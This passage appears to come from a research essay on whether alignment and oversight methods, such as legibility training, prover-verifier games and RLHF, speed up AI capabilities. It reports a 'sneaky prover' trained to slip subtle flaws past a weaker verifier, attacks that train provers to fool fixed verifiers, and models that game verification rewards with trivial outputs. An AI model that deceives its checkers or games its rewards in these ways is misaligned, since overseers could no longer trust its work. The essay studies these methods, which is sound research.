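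The remarks are removed because of their effect on training. The student adjusts its weights in proportion to how badly it predicted each token of the teacher's text. If it gave the correct token probability p, the loss is −log p. With a vocabulary of only two tokens, the squared size of the gradient at the student's output is 2(1 − p)². This is 0.02 when p = 0.9 and 1.62 when p = 0.1, which is 81 times as large. Ding and colleagues found that students kept assigning low probabilities to words like "hmm" and "wait", so those words strongly affect training although they carry no information about the problem. Moving the conclusions causes a different difficulty, because the student learns to state a result before doing the work needed to find it.

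A student model with 32 billion parameters scored 54.2% on AIME 2024 after training on the original traces and 46.9% after training on the rewritten ones. Averaged over four tests of maths, coding and science, its score fell from 69.8% to 63.7%. The four smaller students lost between 6.5 and 11.1 points on average. Students trained on many rewritten traces still did worse than students trained on fewer original ones.

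In 31 questionnaires with four comparisons each, people mostly judged the rewritten traces about as informative as the originals. They weren't asked to check any solutions, and Ding and colleagues chose the changes because they expected them to hurt students. The experiment therefore shows that a change in style can remove much of a trace's teaching value while keeping its content. It doesn't show that legibility training makes such changes, though it might. A verifier doesn't need the prover's hesitations to check a finished solution and may well score solutions higher when they put conclusions first, and no part of the reward favors keeping what a student needs.

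### When the more accurate teacher wins

A teacher's ability matters as well as how it writes, especially on tasks where it has to produce the examples itself. Lù and Reddy (2026), in *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization*, trained small models to use websites by showing them a stronger model's attempts at tasks, keeping those that a judge model marked as successful. Gemini 3 Pro succeeded on 69% to 85% of tasks, depending on the website, and the weaker Gemini 3 Flash on 17% to 53%. In one setting, Flash produced more training examples than Pro, 22,707 against 16,353, because its attempts took more steps, but the students it taught were substantially worse.

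This is the clearest evidence here that an accuracy loss makes a model less useful as a teacher. But the two teachers differ in general ability, whereas a legibility-trained model and its twin would differ only in the last stage of training. And the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse than Gemini 3 Pro on four of the six websites, so a teacher's general reputation was a poor guide to its value for this task.

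Lù and Reddy also found that their student model did better when its training examples included the teacher's written reasoning. The student, which has 9 billion parameters, completed 41.5% of the tasks on a web benchmark after training on the full examples and 33.6% after training on examples with the reasoning removed. They got better examples when they told the teacher to reason more briefly. Students may learn more from concise reasoning, but the teacher also succeeded more often when it reasoned briefly, which could explain the gain.

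In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues trained models on the same questions by distillation and by reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning beat distillation in almost all cases, and distillation followed by reinforcement learning beat both. A developer with an answer key would therefore want good teaching material mainly as a starting point, and the later training might erase some of one teacher's advantage over another. In Cetin and colleagues' experiment, the 7B student of the explaining teacher led the student of DeepSeek-R1 by 2.9 points before reinforcement learning and still led by 2.2 points afterward.

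### An older parallel: robust image models

Adversarial training, the method in Hendrycks and Mazeika's completed questionnaire, provides a much better-controlled case in image recognition. Researchers compared taxed models with untaxed versions that had the same architecture and training data. This case is only a parallel to distillation, because it involves reusing a model's weights, not its outputs.

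Ordinary training picks the weights θ that make the average loss L(x, y; θ) small over images x and labels y. Adversarial training makes the loss small even after an attacker has changed the image:

minimise the average of max L(x + δ, y; θ), over all changes δ of size at most ε

A larger ε makes the model more robust and usually less accurate on ordinary images. In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) tested whether the accuracy loss carried over when they adapted the model to a new task. One architecture scored 73.7% on the ImageNet benchmark with ordinary training and 56.8% with adversarial training at ε = 3, a tax of almost 17 points. After further training on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, the ordinary version scored 96.1% and the robust version 97.3%.

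Across 12 image-classification tasks, the best robust models matched or beat the ordinary ones. The gap was largest when the researchers froze the network and trained only a simple classifier on top. On CIFAR-100, for example, the robust model reached 81.2% accuracy and the ordinary one 60.1%. One hypothesis is that robust training forces a network to ignore patterns that people can't see, so it learns features closer to the ones people use.

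The accuracy loss still mattered, because among models with the same ε, those that scored higher on ImageNet also transferred better, with an R² of 0.97 on CIFAR-10. But the benefit of robustness usually outweighed the harm from lost accuracy. The best ε also varied a lot. It was 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, but roughly ten times smaller for most other tasks, so the best robust model for those tasks had a much smaller tax. A developer who used a single heavily taxed model for every task would not have seen these gains.

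Later results are mixed. *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2022) tested publicly released robust models and found that the more robust ones did worse on clean images in its downstream tasks, and that their robustness didn't carry over to corrupted images. *HybridAugment++* (2023) reports that a network trained to be robust by altering the frequency content of its images adapted better than an ordinary network to most new tasks. But that network was also more accurate on ImageNet, so its robustness came with no tax. Whether robust features are more reusable seems to depend on the task and the method.

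Even so, the 2020 result shows that a tax can be a misleading measure of a model's value to others. The robust networks did worse on ImageNet, but they were a better starting point for many purposes. Salman and colleagues published this result two years before Hendrycks and Mazeika cited the accuracy loss in their example.

### Distilling from a legible model and its twin

None of these experiments distilled from both a model that had incurred a legibility tax and a comparable model that hadn't. Such a test would train two copies of one base model on the same problems with the same amount of compute. One copy would go through the prover-verifier game, and the other would get reward only for correct answers. Both would then write solutions to a new set of questions, and two identical student models would each learn from one set of solutions.

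A prover may have to write its proof without reasoning first, as Kim and Lee's ordinary prover did. If the twin could reason before answering and the legible model couldn't, the experiment would mostly measure the value of reasoning. Both models should therefore write in the same format, and it would help to run the comparison with and without prior reasoning.

The students should learn from two versions of the data. One would contain only questions that both teachers solved, so that any difference between the students comes from how well the solutions teach. The other would contain everything each teacher could produce with a fixed amount of compute, which is what a developer would get. If the legible teacher's students did better in the first version and worse in the second, the tax would be reducing the number of useful solutions the teacher produces without making each one less useful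 for teaching.

Each student would also need a control trained on the same questions and answers with the reasoning removed. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Answer*, define the teaching value of a set of traces in this way:

teaching value = score after training with the traces − score after training on answers alone

Their results show why the tests should include tasks that the students didn't train on. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on one set of multi-step questions. Training on answers alone raised its score on that set from 34.2% to 56.2% but lowered its score on a related set from 51.6% to 47.9%. Training on the model's own correct traces gave 42.6% and 52.1%, respectively. Compared with answers alone, the traces looked harmful on the original task and helpful on the new one, and capabilities spillover is mostly about new tasks.

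A single pair of teachers could show whether a taxed model teaches better or worse than its twin, but not whether the size of the tax predicts how well a model teaches. Testing that would require several legible teachers with different taxes. Researchers could get them by saving the prover after each round of training or by using verifiers of different sizes, since Kirchner and colleagues found that verifier size affects both accuracy and legibility. If larger taxes went with worse students, the tax would be evidence of low spillover through this by-product. If the students' scores were unrelated to the tax, or rose with it, we could infer little from the tax about how useful the solutions are.

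A first attempt might need fewer resources if it used the models of Sivakumaran and colleagues, who trained one version to produce traces that others could follow and another to produce correct answers. The reward for followable traces is very close to transfer utility, so distilling from each version would also show whether training a model for higher transfer utility makes it a better teacher.

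## Experiments on reusing verifiers trained for oversight

Legibility training produces a verifier as well as a prover. A developer could keep only the verifier and use it with a model that never went through the training. How much this would add to general capabilities depends on how well the verifier judges that model's work, and on whether the developer could have built an equally good verifier without any oversight research.

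### How a verifier makes other models better

A developer can use a verifier to pick the best of N answers, which improves the system only while the verifier is running. Using its scores as the reward in reinforcement learning changes the model itself, so any improvement remains after training ends.

Suppose a model solves 60% of problems, and a verifier accepts 90% of correct solutions but also 20% of incorrect ones. Out of 100 solutions, it accepts 54 correct ones and 8 incorrect ones, so an accepted solution is right 54/62 = 87% of the time. In general, if the model's accuracy is p and the verifier accepts correct solutions at rate a and incorrect ones at rate b,

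P(correct | accepted) = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

If the system draws four independent solutions and returns one that the verifier accepted, or any of the four if it accepted none, the answer is right about 86% of the time. More attempts can't take this above 87% without a better verifier, because 13% of accepted solutions are wrong.

The table repeats the calculation for a prover with legibility training and for a model trained only for correctness, using rough accuracies from OpenAI's experiment. The verifier's acceptance rates are invented.

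| Model | One attempt | Four attempts, verifier accepts 20% of wrong solutions | Four attempts, verifier accepts 5% of wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legible prover | 60% | 86% | 93% |
| Correctness-only model | 80% | 95% | 98% |

A developer who cared only about accuracy would pair the verifier with the correctness-only model and go from 80% to 95%, and the legible prover's tax would not affect that gain. But the table assumes that the verifier judges both models' solutions equally well, which is doubtful because OpenAI's correctness-only solutions became unintelligible late in training. If the verifier accepted only 60% of that model's correct solutions and 40% of its incorrect ones, four attempts would give 85%, slightly less than the legible prover gets with the original verifier. In that case, the verifier would help the legible prover more than the correctness-only model.

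A verifier's mistakes matter more when it supplies the reward, because reinforcement learning rewards the model for finding the verifier's blind spots. A model choosing among four solutions runs into them only by chance. A verifier used as a reward therefore has to stay accurate against a model that is, in effect, trained to fool it, as the prover-verifier game also requires.

### What OpenAI found about its verifiers

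Kirchner and colleagues measured whether their verifiers got better at picking correct solutions. Ordinary best-of-N accuracy would rise in later rounds even if only the prover improved, so they sampled up to 2,560 solutions per test problem and gave the verifier sets that were half correct and half incorrect. They could use only problems with enough solutions of both kinds. The verifier's top choice was correct more often in later rounds.

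However, each verifier judged solutions from its own round's prover, and those solutions became clearer over the rounds, so part of the improvement may come from the prover. A developer would want to know how well the verifiers picked among solutions from the correctness-only model, but the researchers didn't report this.

Their attack tests separate the two better. They held a verifier fixed, trained a new prover only to fool it, and counted the training steps until the prover succeeded. They repeated this with three rewards for the prover, because a verifier might resist only the kind of attack it had seen. Verifiers from later rounds generally took longer to fool, and larger verifiers were harder to exploit. After the first round of training, no attack fooled a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's compute within 8,000 steps. Two of the three attacks kept working until the fifth round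 when the verifier had a thousandth of the prover's compute.

Legibility training produces a smaller verifier than a developer would choose to build. Oversight researchers want a small verifier because it has to stand in for a person who is less capable than the model. In the variant where the verifier's score was the whole reward, however, larger verifiers, up to the size of the prover, led to higher peak accuracy.

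A verifier could also score well in the game for reasons that don't carry over to other models. Kirchner and colleagues trained a very small classifier to tell the helpful prover's solutions from the sneaky prover's. It was almost perfect by the end of the first round but no better than chance in the last. Because helpful solutions are mostly right and sneaky ones mostly wrong, a verifier trained on early-round data can learn to spot the sneaky prover's style and still get most labels right. That skill doesn't help it judge solutions from a model that has no sneaky role. With an alternative reward, which gave the same low score to every solution that didn't suit the prover's role, the two kinds of solution stayed easy to tell apart throughout training.

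It isn't clear whether a larger tax goes with a better or worse verifier. Over the rounds of a single run, the prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool, so the tax fell as the verifier improved. But in a run where the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover was accurate and the verifier didn't become more robust from round to round. A verifier a thousandth of that size did become more robust, but its prover had a tax. The size of the tax alone therefore didn't show which run had produced the more useful verifier.

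The sneaky prover is a by-product too. Its errors became subtler with training, until most of each wrong solution was sound and the flaw was confined to one place. Kirchner and colleagues suggest using the sneaky prover to train critique models, which point out mistakes in other models' work. A developer could use such a critic to improve its models, although the researchers didn't train one.

### A proof verifier as the reward

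In 2025, DeepSeek used a verifier to train a model to write mathematical proofs. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo et al., 2025) explains that rewarding correct final answers had worked so well that models were saturating the contests that grade only answers. But many proof problems have no numerical answer to check, and a model can reach a correct answer through bad reasoning. Oversight methods are meant for a similar situation, in which nobody has an answer key.

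The training had four parts:

1. Mathematicians scored a sample of the model's proofs, giving 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or omitted details, and 0 for one with fatal flaws. The verifier learned to write an analysis of a proof and then give a score s′, earning 1 − |s′ − s| when the mathematicians' score was s.
2. This reward had a gap, since a verifier could invent faults that didn't exist and still earn full marks by giving the right score. The developers therefore trained a meta-verifier, which checks whether the faults in an analysis are real and justify the score, and multiplied the verifier's reward by its rating. On the meta-verifier's own ratings, the average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores stayed equally accurate.
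3. The generator, which corresponds to the prover, wrote a proof followed by an assessment of it. The verifier's score for the proof counted for 76% of the reward, and the accuracy and quality of the self-assessment for 24%.
4. As the generator improved, its proofs became harder to judge, so the developers retrained the verifier on them. They labelled each new proof by running many analyses and having the meta-verifier check the faults these reported. In the last two rounds, this process replaced human labelling entirely.

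The reward in the third step gives the generator partial credit for admitting that a proof failed. A proof with a fatal flaw earns 0 if the generator claims it is perfect, and 0.24 if the generator admits the flaw and describes it well. A proof with minor errors earns 0.38 + 0.24 = 0.62 with an accurate assessment, and a correct proof with a good assessment earns 1. Shao and colleagues added this because the generator had tended to declare its own proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws in them.

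The finished model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded these proofs. The model used a great deal of compute, starting with 64 proofs of each problem and 64 analyses of each proof, then writing hundreds of refined proofs per round for up to 16 rounds. It relied on verification both as a reward during training and to choose among answers afterwards.

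Shao and colleagues didn't report a version trained without the verifier, so the scores don't show how much the verifier contributed. Some narrower evidence comes from a test on 31 problems from the 2024 Olympiad shortlist. The average quality of the model's proofs rose as it had more chances to revise them using its own assessments, and the proofs it rated highest were better than average. But the developers graded the proofs with their own final verifier, which probably shares some of the generator's blind spots.

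The training also rewarded something close to legibility. The scoring rules halved the mark for solutions that omitted details, and the prompt asked for a solution that was "exceptionally comprehensive and easy-to-follow". A proof with gaps is an incomplete answer, so for proofs this adds no extra demand. OpenAI measured its tax on school problems, where only the final number counts and a model can get it right with unreadable working. When the task is to produce checkable working, training for legibility may carry no tax and may even be the main source of improvement.

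DeepSeek's system differs from an oversight method in other respects. The generator began each round from the verifier's weights, and in the final system one model both wrote and checked the proofs, so no weaker judge was involved. The developers also did not test whether people found the proofs easier to check.

### Training the generator and the verifier together

Several other groups have trained models using verifiers. Some of these verifiers have an easier job than the one in the prover-verifier game, because they see the correct answer and only decide whether the model's answer matches it, for example whether 0.5 and 1/2 are the same. *Cooper* (2025) trains a verifier of this kind alongside the model it rewards. The verifier has 1.5 billion parameters and got 89.4% right on a benchmark of maths verification, compared with 79.9% for a rule-based program and 47–52% for ordinary reward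 models that didn't see the reference answer.

Even this easier kind of checking affects the trained model's performance. *CoSineVerifier* (2025) reports gains of 1.7–6.6% on the AIME 2024 maths contest and 1.8–6.0% on AIME 2025 when its verifier supplied the reward for training a 4-billion-parameter model. A weaker rule-based checker gave worse results. But a developer with an answer key has little use for a verifier from legibility training, because that verifier's advantage is that it can judge a solution without an answer key.

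Training a model to verify solutions can also make it better at solving problems. *V1* (2026) rewards a model both for writing programs that pass all their tests and for ranking pairs of its own programs by quality. This improved the model's single-attempt accuracy compared with ordinary reinforcement learning. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) similarly rewards a model on some examples for solving a problem and on others for correctly judging whether one of its earlier solutions was right.

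*V1* also describes a way this can go wrong. If the verification training includes pairs in which both programs are incorrect, the model may start writing empty or obviously wrong programs, because these are easy to judge and judging them earns reward. This is an extreme form of the legibility tax, in which the output is trivial to check but useless. The designers of these systems therefore have to manage a tension between solving and checking that oversight researchers also study, although the designers are not interested in oversight itself.

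*CoVerRL* (2026) uses no answer key. Its baseline, TTRL, trains a model on the answer most of its own attempts agree on, which fails when the attempts share a mistake. *CoVerRL* trains a verifier together with the generator to filter out these mistakes. Averaged over several benchmarks, final accuracy was 5.7%, 5.9% and 4.7% higher than TTRL's for the three models tested. The accuracy of their first answers, before any correction, rose by 3.8%, 3.2% and 2.7%. The verifiers improved far more. One small model's accuracy at checking its own solutions on the AMC, a school maths contest, rose from 28.5% to 64.4%.

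These gains may depend on continuing to train the verifier. In *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026), a generator whose verifier stayed fixed did worse on all five benchmarks than one whose verifier kept learning, and the fixed verifier's error rate grew as the generator improved. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025) also considers fixed generators, and warns that a verifier trained on poor solutions can overfit to them. It presents RL-Tango, which trains both models jointly, as a remedy.

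If verifiers become outdated this quickly, one from an oversight experiment would be of little lasting use to a developer with a stronger generator. The procedure for keeping a verifier ahead of a model that is learning to exploit it could still spill over. In OpenAI's game, that meant saving the tricks of earlier provers and retraining the verifier on them. The procedure's usefulness doesn't depend on how many problems the helpful prover got right.

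### Reports of a "universal verifier" at OpenAI

On 4 August 2025, three days before OpenAI released GPT-5, the technology news outlet The Information published *Why 'Universal Verifiers' Are OpenAI's Secret Weapon*. Stephanie Palazzolo and Rocket Drew wrote that reinforcement learning works best when researchers can quickly verify answers, and that it had become popular partly because AI could write large numbers of training questions in fields such as biology and medicine. According to secondhand accounts of the article, the technique uses one model to check and grade another's answers with the help of outside sources. Many people linked it to OpenAI's gold-medal result at the 2025 Olympiad.

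The reporting on a universal verifier describes an unpublished method. In its GPT-5 system card, OpenAI says the reasoning versions learned to reason through reinforcement learning, which would be true with or without such a verifier.

The blog post *How Confident Are You, ChatGPT?* argues that a verifier made from a language model would be imperfect, so a model in training would learn to fool it. It suggests that OpenAI instead trained the Olympiad model to be calibrated, rewarding it for being confident when right and penalising it for being confident when wrong. As evidence, it cites Noam Brown, who worked on the Olympiad project and said the model wrote remarks such as "good" and "seems hard" as it worked, and admitted that it couldn't solve the sixth problem. The post concludes that the model had absorbed the ability to verify and didn't have access to a separate verifier.

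That evidence doesn't distinguish the two explanations well. Training with a verifier like DeepSeek's, which explicitly rewarded accurate self-assessment, would likely also produce a model that recognises its own failures. DeepSeek's model learned to identify the flaws in proofs it couldn't complete. The absence of a separate verifier during the exam is weak evidence about whether one supplied the reward during training. A generator can learn to fool its verifier, but DeepSeek retrained the verifier as the generator improved, which controlled the problem well enough to get strong results.

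The evidence that the universal verifier grew out of OpenAI's prover-verifier games, published a year earlier, is mostly that the same company did both. In secondhand accounts, the universal verifier has more compute and more information than the model it grades, while OpenAI's legibility experiment used a much weaker verifier. If the universal verifier did grow out of that work, a method with a measured tax would have contributed to one of the most capable models of its time.

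### How much oversight research contributed

Using verifiers to raise accuracy is older than legibility training. In 2021, Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI published *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, in which a model wrote many solutions to each problem and a trained verifier picked the one to submit, with the aim of improving maths performance. Kirchner and colleagues took the school maths problems for their oversight work from this capabilities paper. Using a learned model's score as a reward has roots in safety research, since Paul Christiano and Jan Leike helped introduce it for human preferences in 2017, but that was well before anyone measured a legibility tax.

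DeepSeek's paper has 18 references, none of them to oversight research. This is only weak evidence that oversight research did not influence its verifier, because the list also omits the 2021 maths verifiers, an obvious predecessor that the developers very probably knew. DeepSeek's motive and design are better evidence. It had its own reason to build a verifier, since proofs have no answer key, and it cites a Google DeepMind model's Olympiad result as showing that language models could verify complex proofs. It also left out the two features that distinguish the prover-verifier game, a verifier much weaker than the prover and a prover that practises deception. *ProofVerifier* (2026), a later framework for checking proofs written in ordinary language, cites *DeepSeekMath-V2* and earlier papers on generative verifiers and reward models, so this line of work now has its own predecessors.

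The two kinds of research are also harder to separate than a list of citations suggests. *Let's Verify Step by Step*, an OpenAI paper on training with feedback on each step of a solution, had both Leike and Cobbe among its authors. Kirchner and colleagues cite it as work that used expensive human supervision to train models that can solve maths. It could be classed as oversight research that spilled over into capabilities or as capabilities research that happened to help oversight, depending on which author one considers.

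Researchers would probably have used verifiers to select outputs and reward proofs even without any research on legibility. They would likely have adopted joint training too, because anyone who uses a verifier as a reward soon finds that the generator improves beyond what the verifier can judge. The actual spillover from OpenAI's verifiers is therefore small, for reasons unrelated to the prover's tax. If other researchers had not already been working on verifiers, the same experiment with the same tax could have had a large spillover.

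Adversarial training with a sneaky prover is the part most likely to be new to developers, and the data to estimate its value may already exist. OpenAI's first verifier trained only on ordinary solutions from the original prover, much as a verifier from 2021 would have. Kirchner and colleagues could compare it with the final-round verifier by using each to select among solutions from the correctness-only model, or as the reward for a new model on problems without an answer key. The difference in accuracy would measure what the oversight training added to the verifier for someone who doesn't intend to use the legible prover.

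## A historical case: RLHF was published with a measured tax

The legibility experiment OpenAI published in 2024 is too recent to show what happens in the long run to a method that starts out with a tax, but RLHF has a longer record. In March 2022, OpenAI researchers reported that RLHF had lowered their model's scores on several standard tests. By the end of that year, OpenAI had used it to train ChatGPT. RLHF isn't strictly an oversight method, because it trains a model to write what people prefer, whether or not they can check it. But oversight proposals such as debate build on it, and its history is unusually well documented.

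### The losses OpenAI measured and how it repaired them

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT in three steps. They first trained the model to imitate answers written by contractors. Contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to each prompt, and the researchers trained a separate reward model to predict the rankings. Finally, they trained the model with reinforcement learning, using the reward model's score as the reward. They made versions of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters.

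This training made the model worse at SQuADv2 (reading comprehension), DROP (questions about a passage that require counting or comparing numbers), HellaSwag (choosing the sensible continuation of a text) and French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues called this an alignment tax and looked for a way to remove it.

Their repair was to keep training the model on ordinary text while it practised. The full objective, which training tries to make as large as possible, is

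average of [r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))] + γ × average of log π(z)

Here r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x, π is the probability the model in training assigns to a text, and π₀ is the probability it assigned before reinforcement learning. The β term penalises the model for diverging from π₀. The γ term rewards it for still predicting z, a passage from the original pretraining data.

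The table gives the scores of the 175-billion-parameter models, with and without worked examples in the prompt. Higher scores are better, but the tests use different scales.

| Test | Worked examples | GPT-3 | RLHF alone | RLHF with pretraining text mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | Yes | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| SQuADv2 | No | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP | Yes | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| DROP | No | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
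| French to English | Yes | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| French to English | No | 38.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| HellaSwag | Yes | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| HellaSwag | No | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

With worked examples in the prompt, the repair removed the loss on SQuADv2, recovered about three-quarters of the losses on DROP and translation, and raised the HellaSwag score above its original level. Without worked examples, the model still scored 12 points lower than GPT-3 on DROP. Most of that loss came before the reinforcement learning: the model trained only to imitate the contractors scored 15.8 on DROP.

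Ouyang and colleagues also tried a simpler repair on the smallest model, increasing β to keep it closer to its starting point. Even at 100 times the default value, this didn't fix the performance losses, and it greatly reduced the reward. Fixing them apparently required more training on the pretraining data. Rehearsing old data is a long-standing way to stop a neural network from forgetting, so this follow-up research probably taught other developers little that they could use elsewhere. Including this data doubled the training time of the reinforcement learning stage, but for the largest model the whole stage still took less than 2% of the compute that OpenAI had used to pretrain GPT-3.

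### What people preferred

OpenAI's contractors compared the models' answers to prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. They even preferred the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 with examples.

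The small InstructGPT did worse than the large GPT-3 on standard tests. With worked examples in the prompt, it scored 23.9 on DROP and 55.9 on HellaSwag, against 35.3 and 79.1 for GPT-3. It was also far behind on SQuADv2 and translation. The gap is not a tax, because the two models differ in size, but anyone choosing by these scores would have picked the model that people liked less.

A likely reason is that the tests covered only a small part of what customers did with the models. Classification and question answering made up about 18% of the prompts, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on two large collections of standard language tasks, and contractors preferred InstructGPT to the resulting models 78% and 79% of the time. Leike, one of the project's leaders, thinks most customers would have preferred InstructGPT to a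 base model of similar size even if OpenAI had spent a lot of extra inference compute on the base model. If he is right, converting the benchmark loss into compute would give a positive tax for a model that most customers would still have preferred.

The paper that reported the tax also contained strong evidence that RLHF was commercially valuable. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that RLHF made models more helpful to users, "more so than a 100x model size increase", and suggested that investing in alignment was more cost-effective than training larger models, at least for their customers' tasks. A developer with no interest in alignment could have adopted RLHF for these reasons.

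### The tax at different model sizes

A month later, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reported the Anthropic result mentioned earlier, that alignment training hurt models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters and helped larger ones. This result was based on average accuracy over seven sets of questions covering general knowledge, science and everyday reasoning. The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved when the prompt contained no worked examples and stayed level when it did. An earlier Anthropic paper, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), found that modest alignment interventions did not reduce the performance of large models.

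Bai and colleagues suggest that larger models learn new skills from fewer examples and forget less. They also mention that their experiment may have favoured the large models. They collected the human feedback with 52-billion-parameter models, so the data may have suited models of that size, and their multiple-choice format tended to help large models and hurt small ones.

The pattern was the same for programming. Models already trained on Python code received RLHF on ordinary conversations, which contained hardly any code. The small models got worse at writing programs and the large ones got better. The gains were modest, though, and prompting the original code model with a couple of examples worked slightly better than RLHF. Together with the lack of any gain when prompts contained worked examples, this suggests that RLHF mostly made it easier to use abilities the large models already had.

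OpenAI's results don't fit the idea that the tax shrinks with model size. Before the repair, and with worked examples in the prompt, the 175-billion-parameter model lost more than either smaller model on all four tests in the table above. On SQuADv2, the losses were 10.8 points at 1.3 billion parameters, 10.0 at 6 billion and 17.8 at 175 billion. The choice of tests could explain the difference from Anthropic's results, since only HellaSwag was used by both. The size of the reward models could also explain it. According to Bai and colleagues, OpenAI's reward models had at most 6 billion parameters, so the largest InstructGPT learned from a much smaller model, and they found that larger reward models were more robust.

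In spring 2022, a reader could therefore have concluded that RLHF imposed an alignment tax on large models or that it improved them, depending on the paper. Neither result was much evidence of how useful people would find a model trained with RLHF as a chatbot.

### The dispute over how far RLHF research sped up AI

RLHF spread quickly. By 2023, it and its variants were "what all the labs are doing" to align current models, according to *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*. The tax did not prevent labs from adopting RLHF. It is harder to say how much safety researchers' work on RLHF sped up AI progress.

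Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, defended that work in January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he made three arguments that do not rely on the benchmark losses. He argued that RLHF mattered little to AI companies' income at the time, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well and other tricks could fix many obvious problems. He expected RLHF to matter more as models improved, but thought companies would then have had more reason to develop it themselves. He also thought that avoiding RLHF would have led people to underestimate AI systems for longer, with slower progress at first and a more abrupt change later.

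Christiano guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years, and perhaps brought powerful AI a few days closer. He thought this made him one of the top 100 people accelerating AI, but not one of the top 10. He added that "in some sense this is a big acceleration".

The main critic in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* argued that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft. The critic estimated the effect at about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano replied that the underlying model had improved a lot since GPT-3, that OpenAI had made ChatGPT easy for anyone to use, and that the public had not noticed how good language models had become. He thought the effect would have been very similar if OpenAI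 had instead trained the model to imitate good dialogues.

They came closer once they compared numbers. The critic estimated total AI investment at $200–500 billion in 2023, and Christiano accepted that ChatGPT might have added $10 billion to that, or 2–5%. He estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed advanced AI by one to four weeks. The critic estimated 8–16 weeks, partly because the new money would go more directly towards building very general AI systems. These estimates are for ChatGPT as a whole. The critic attributed at least half of its impact to RLHF, which implies that RLHF accounts for at least four to eight weeks. Christiano thought imitation would have worked nearly as well, which implies that RLHF accounts for a small part of his one to four weeks. Both ranges are guesses, but the gap between them depends heavily on two factual questions.

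#### Would imitation have worked as well?

OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 by imitation and text-davinci-003 with RLHF, so comparing them is an imperfect test of the two methods. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested real but modest differences, but other commenters pointed out that the models may also differ in pretraining data. The imitation data for text-davinci-002 consisted of outputs that human reviewers had rated highly, so that model also relied on human feedback.

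In a cleaner comparison that OpenAI had published, contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT about 73% of the time over a model of the same size trained only to imitate example answers. That is a substantial advantage for RLHF, although a win rate doesn't measure how much better the answers were, and more or better examples might have narrowed the gap.

The critic later pointed to Sydney, the chatbot that Microsoft released in its Bing search engine in February 2023, which became notorious for hostile replies. Based on guesses by the writer Gwern, the critic believed that Microsoft had trained Sydney without RLHF and ended up with an economically unviable product. Another commenter blamed poor training, since Sydney repeated itself in ways that earlier models without RLHF did not. Sydney is weak evidence about RLHF because nobody in the discussion knew how Microsoft had trained it. One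 commenter also argued that average accuracy on ordinary test questions may be a poor guide to how a chatbot behaves when thousands of people try to make it misbehave. That would explain why companies valued RLHF highly even though it barely changed benchmark scores.

#### Would someone else have done it soon anyway?

Christiano thought that John Schulman's team, which he believed had built ChatGPT, would have developed RLHF or something equally good without him. The critic objected that Schulman also cared about safety. The critic added that no capabilities-focused lab had set up its own RLHF pipeline except Anthropic, whose staff had largely come from OpenAI.

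The claim about other labs is not quite right. Leike lists DeepMind's dialogue model Sparrow among the assistants whose developers used the same steps. But Geoffrey Irving, who started OpenAI's work on human feedback for language models, had by then moved to DeepMind and was a senior author of the Sparrow paper. The early projects were therefore closely connected, so they don't show that unconnected labs would have developed RLHF at about the same time. There is better evidence that capabilities researchers would have come up with verifiers or decomposition on their own.

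A different commenter argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work had achieved nothing for safety either. Christiano answered that "doing things sooner and in a different way matters", and that speeding things up is the main effect of most research. By the same reasoning, a technique that arrives a year early can harmfully speed up AI even if it was sure to arrive eventually.

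Christiano found a different criticism of his work more compelling, that safety researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and worked on something else, because most of the research meant to build on it did not work well even with models as large as GPT-3. He had expected debate and decomposition to become interesting with much smaller models, and he was wrong by about two orders of magnitude. Anyone who measured the tax on either method during those years would have been testing it on models that were far too weak.

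#### Making AI useful, or making it more able

In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), the scientist and writer Michael Nielsen criticises Christiano's defence. He calls practical alignment work "extremely accelerationist". He thinks newspapers would still be giving AI only minor mentions if ChatGPT had behaved like Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users easily led into saying terrible things. He compares alignment techniques to the systems that control when a nuclear bomb goes off, since nobody would build bombs that exploded at random. He thinks Christiano only partly faces up to how much his work will hasten dangerous systems.

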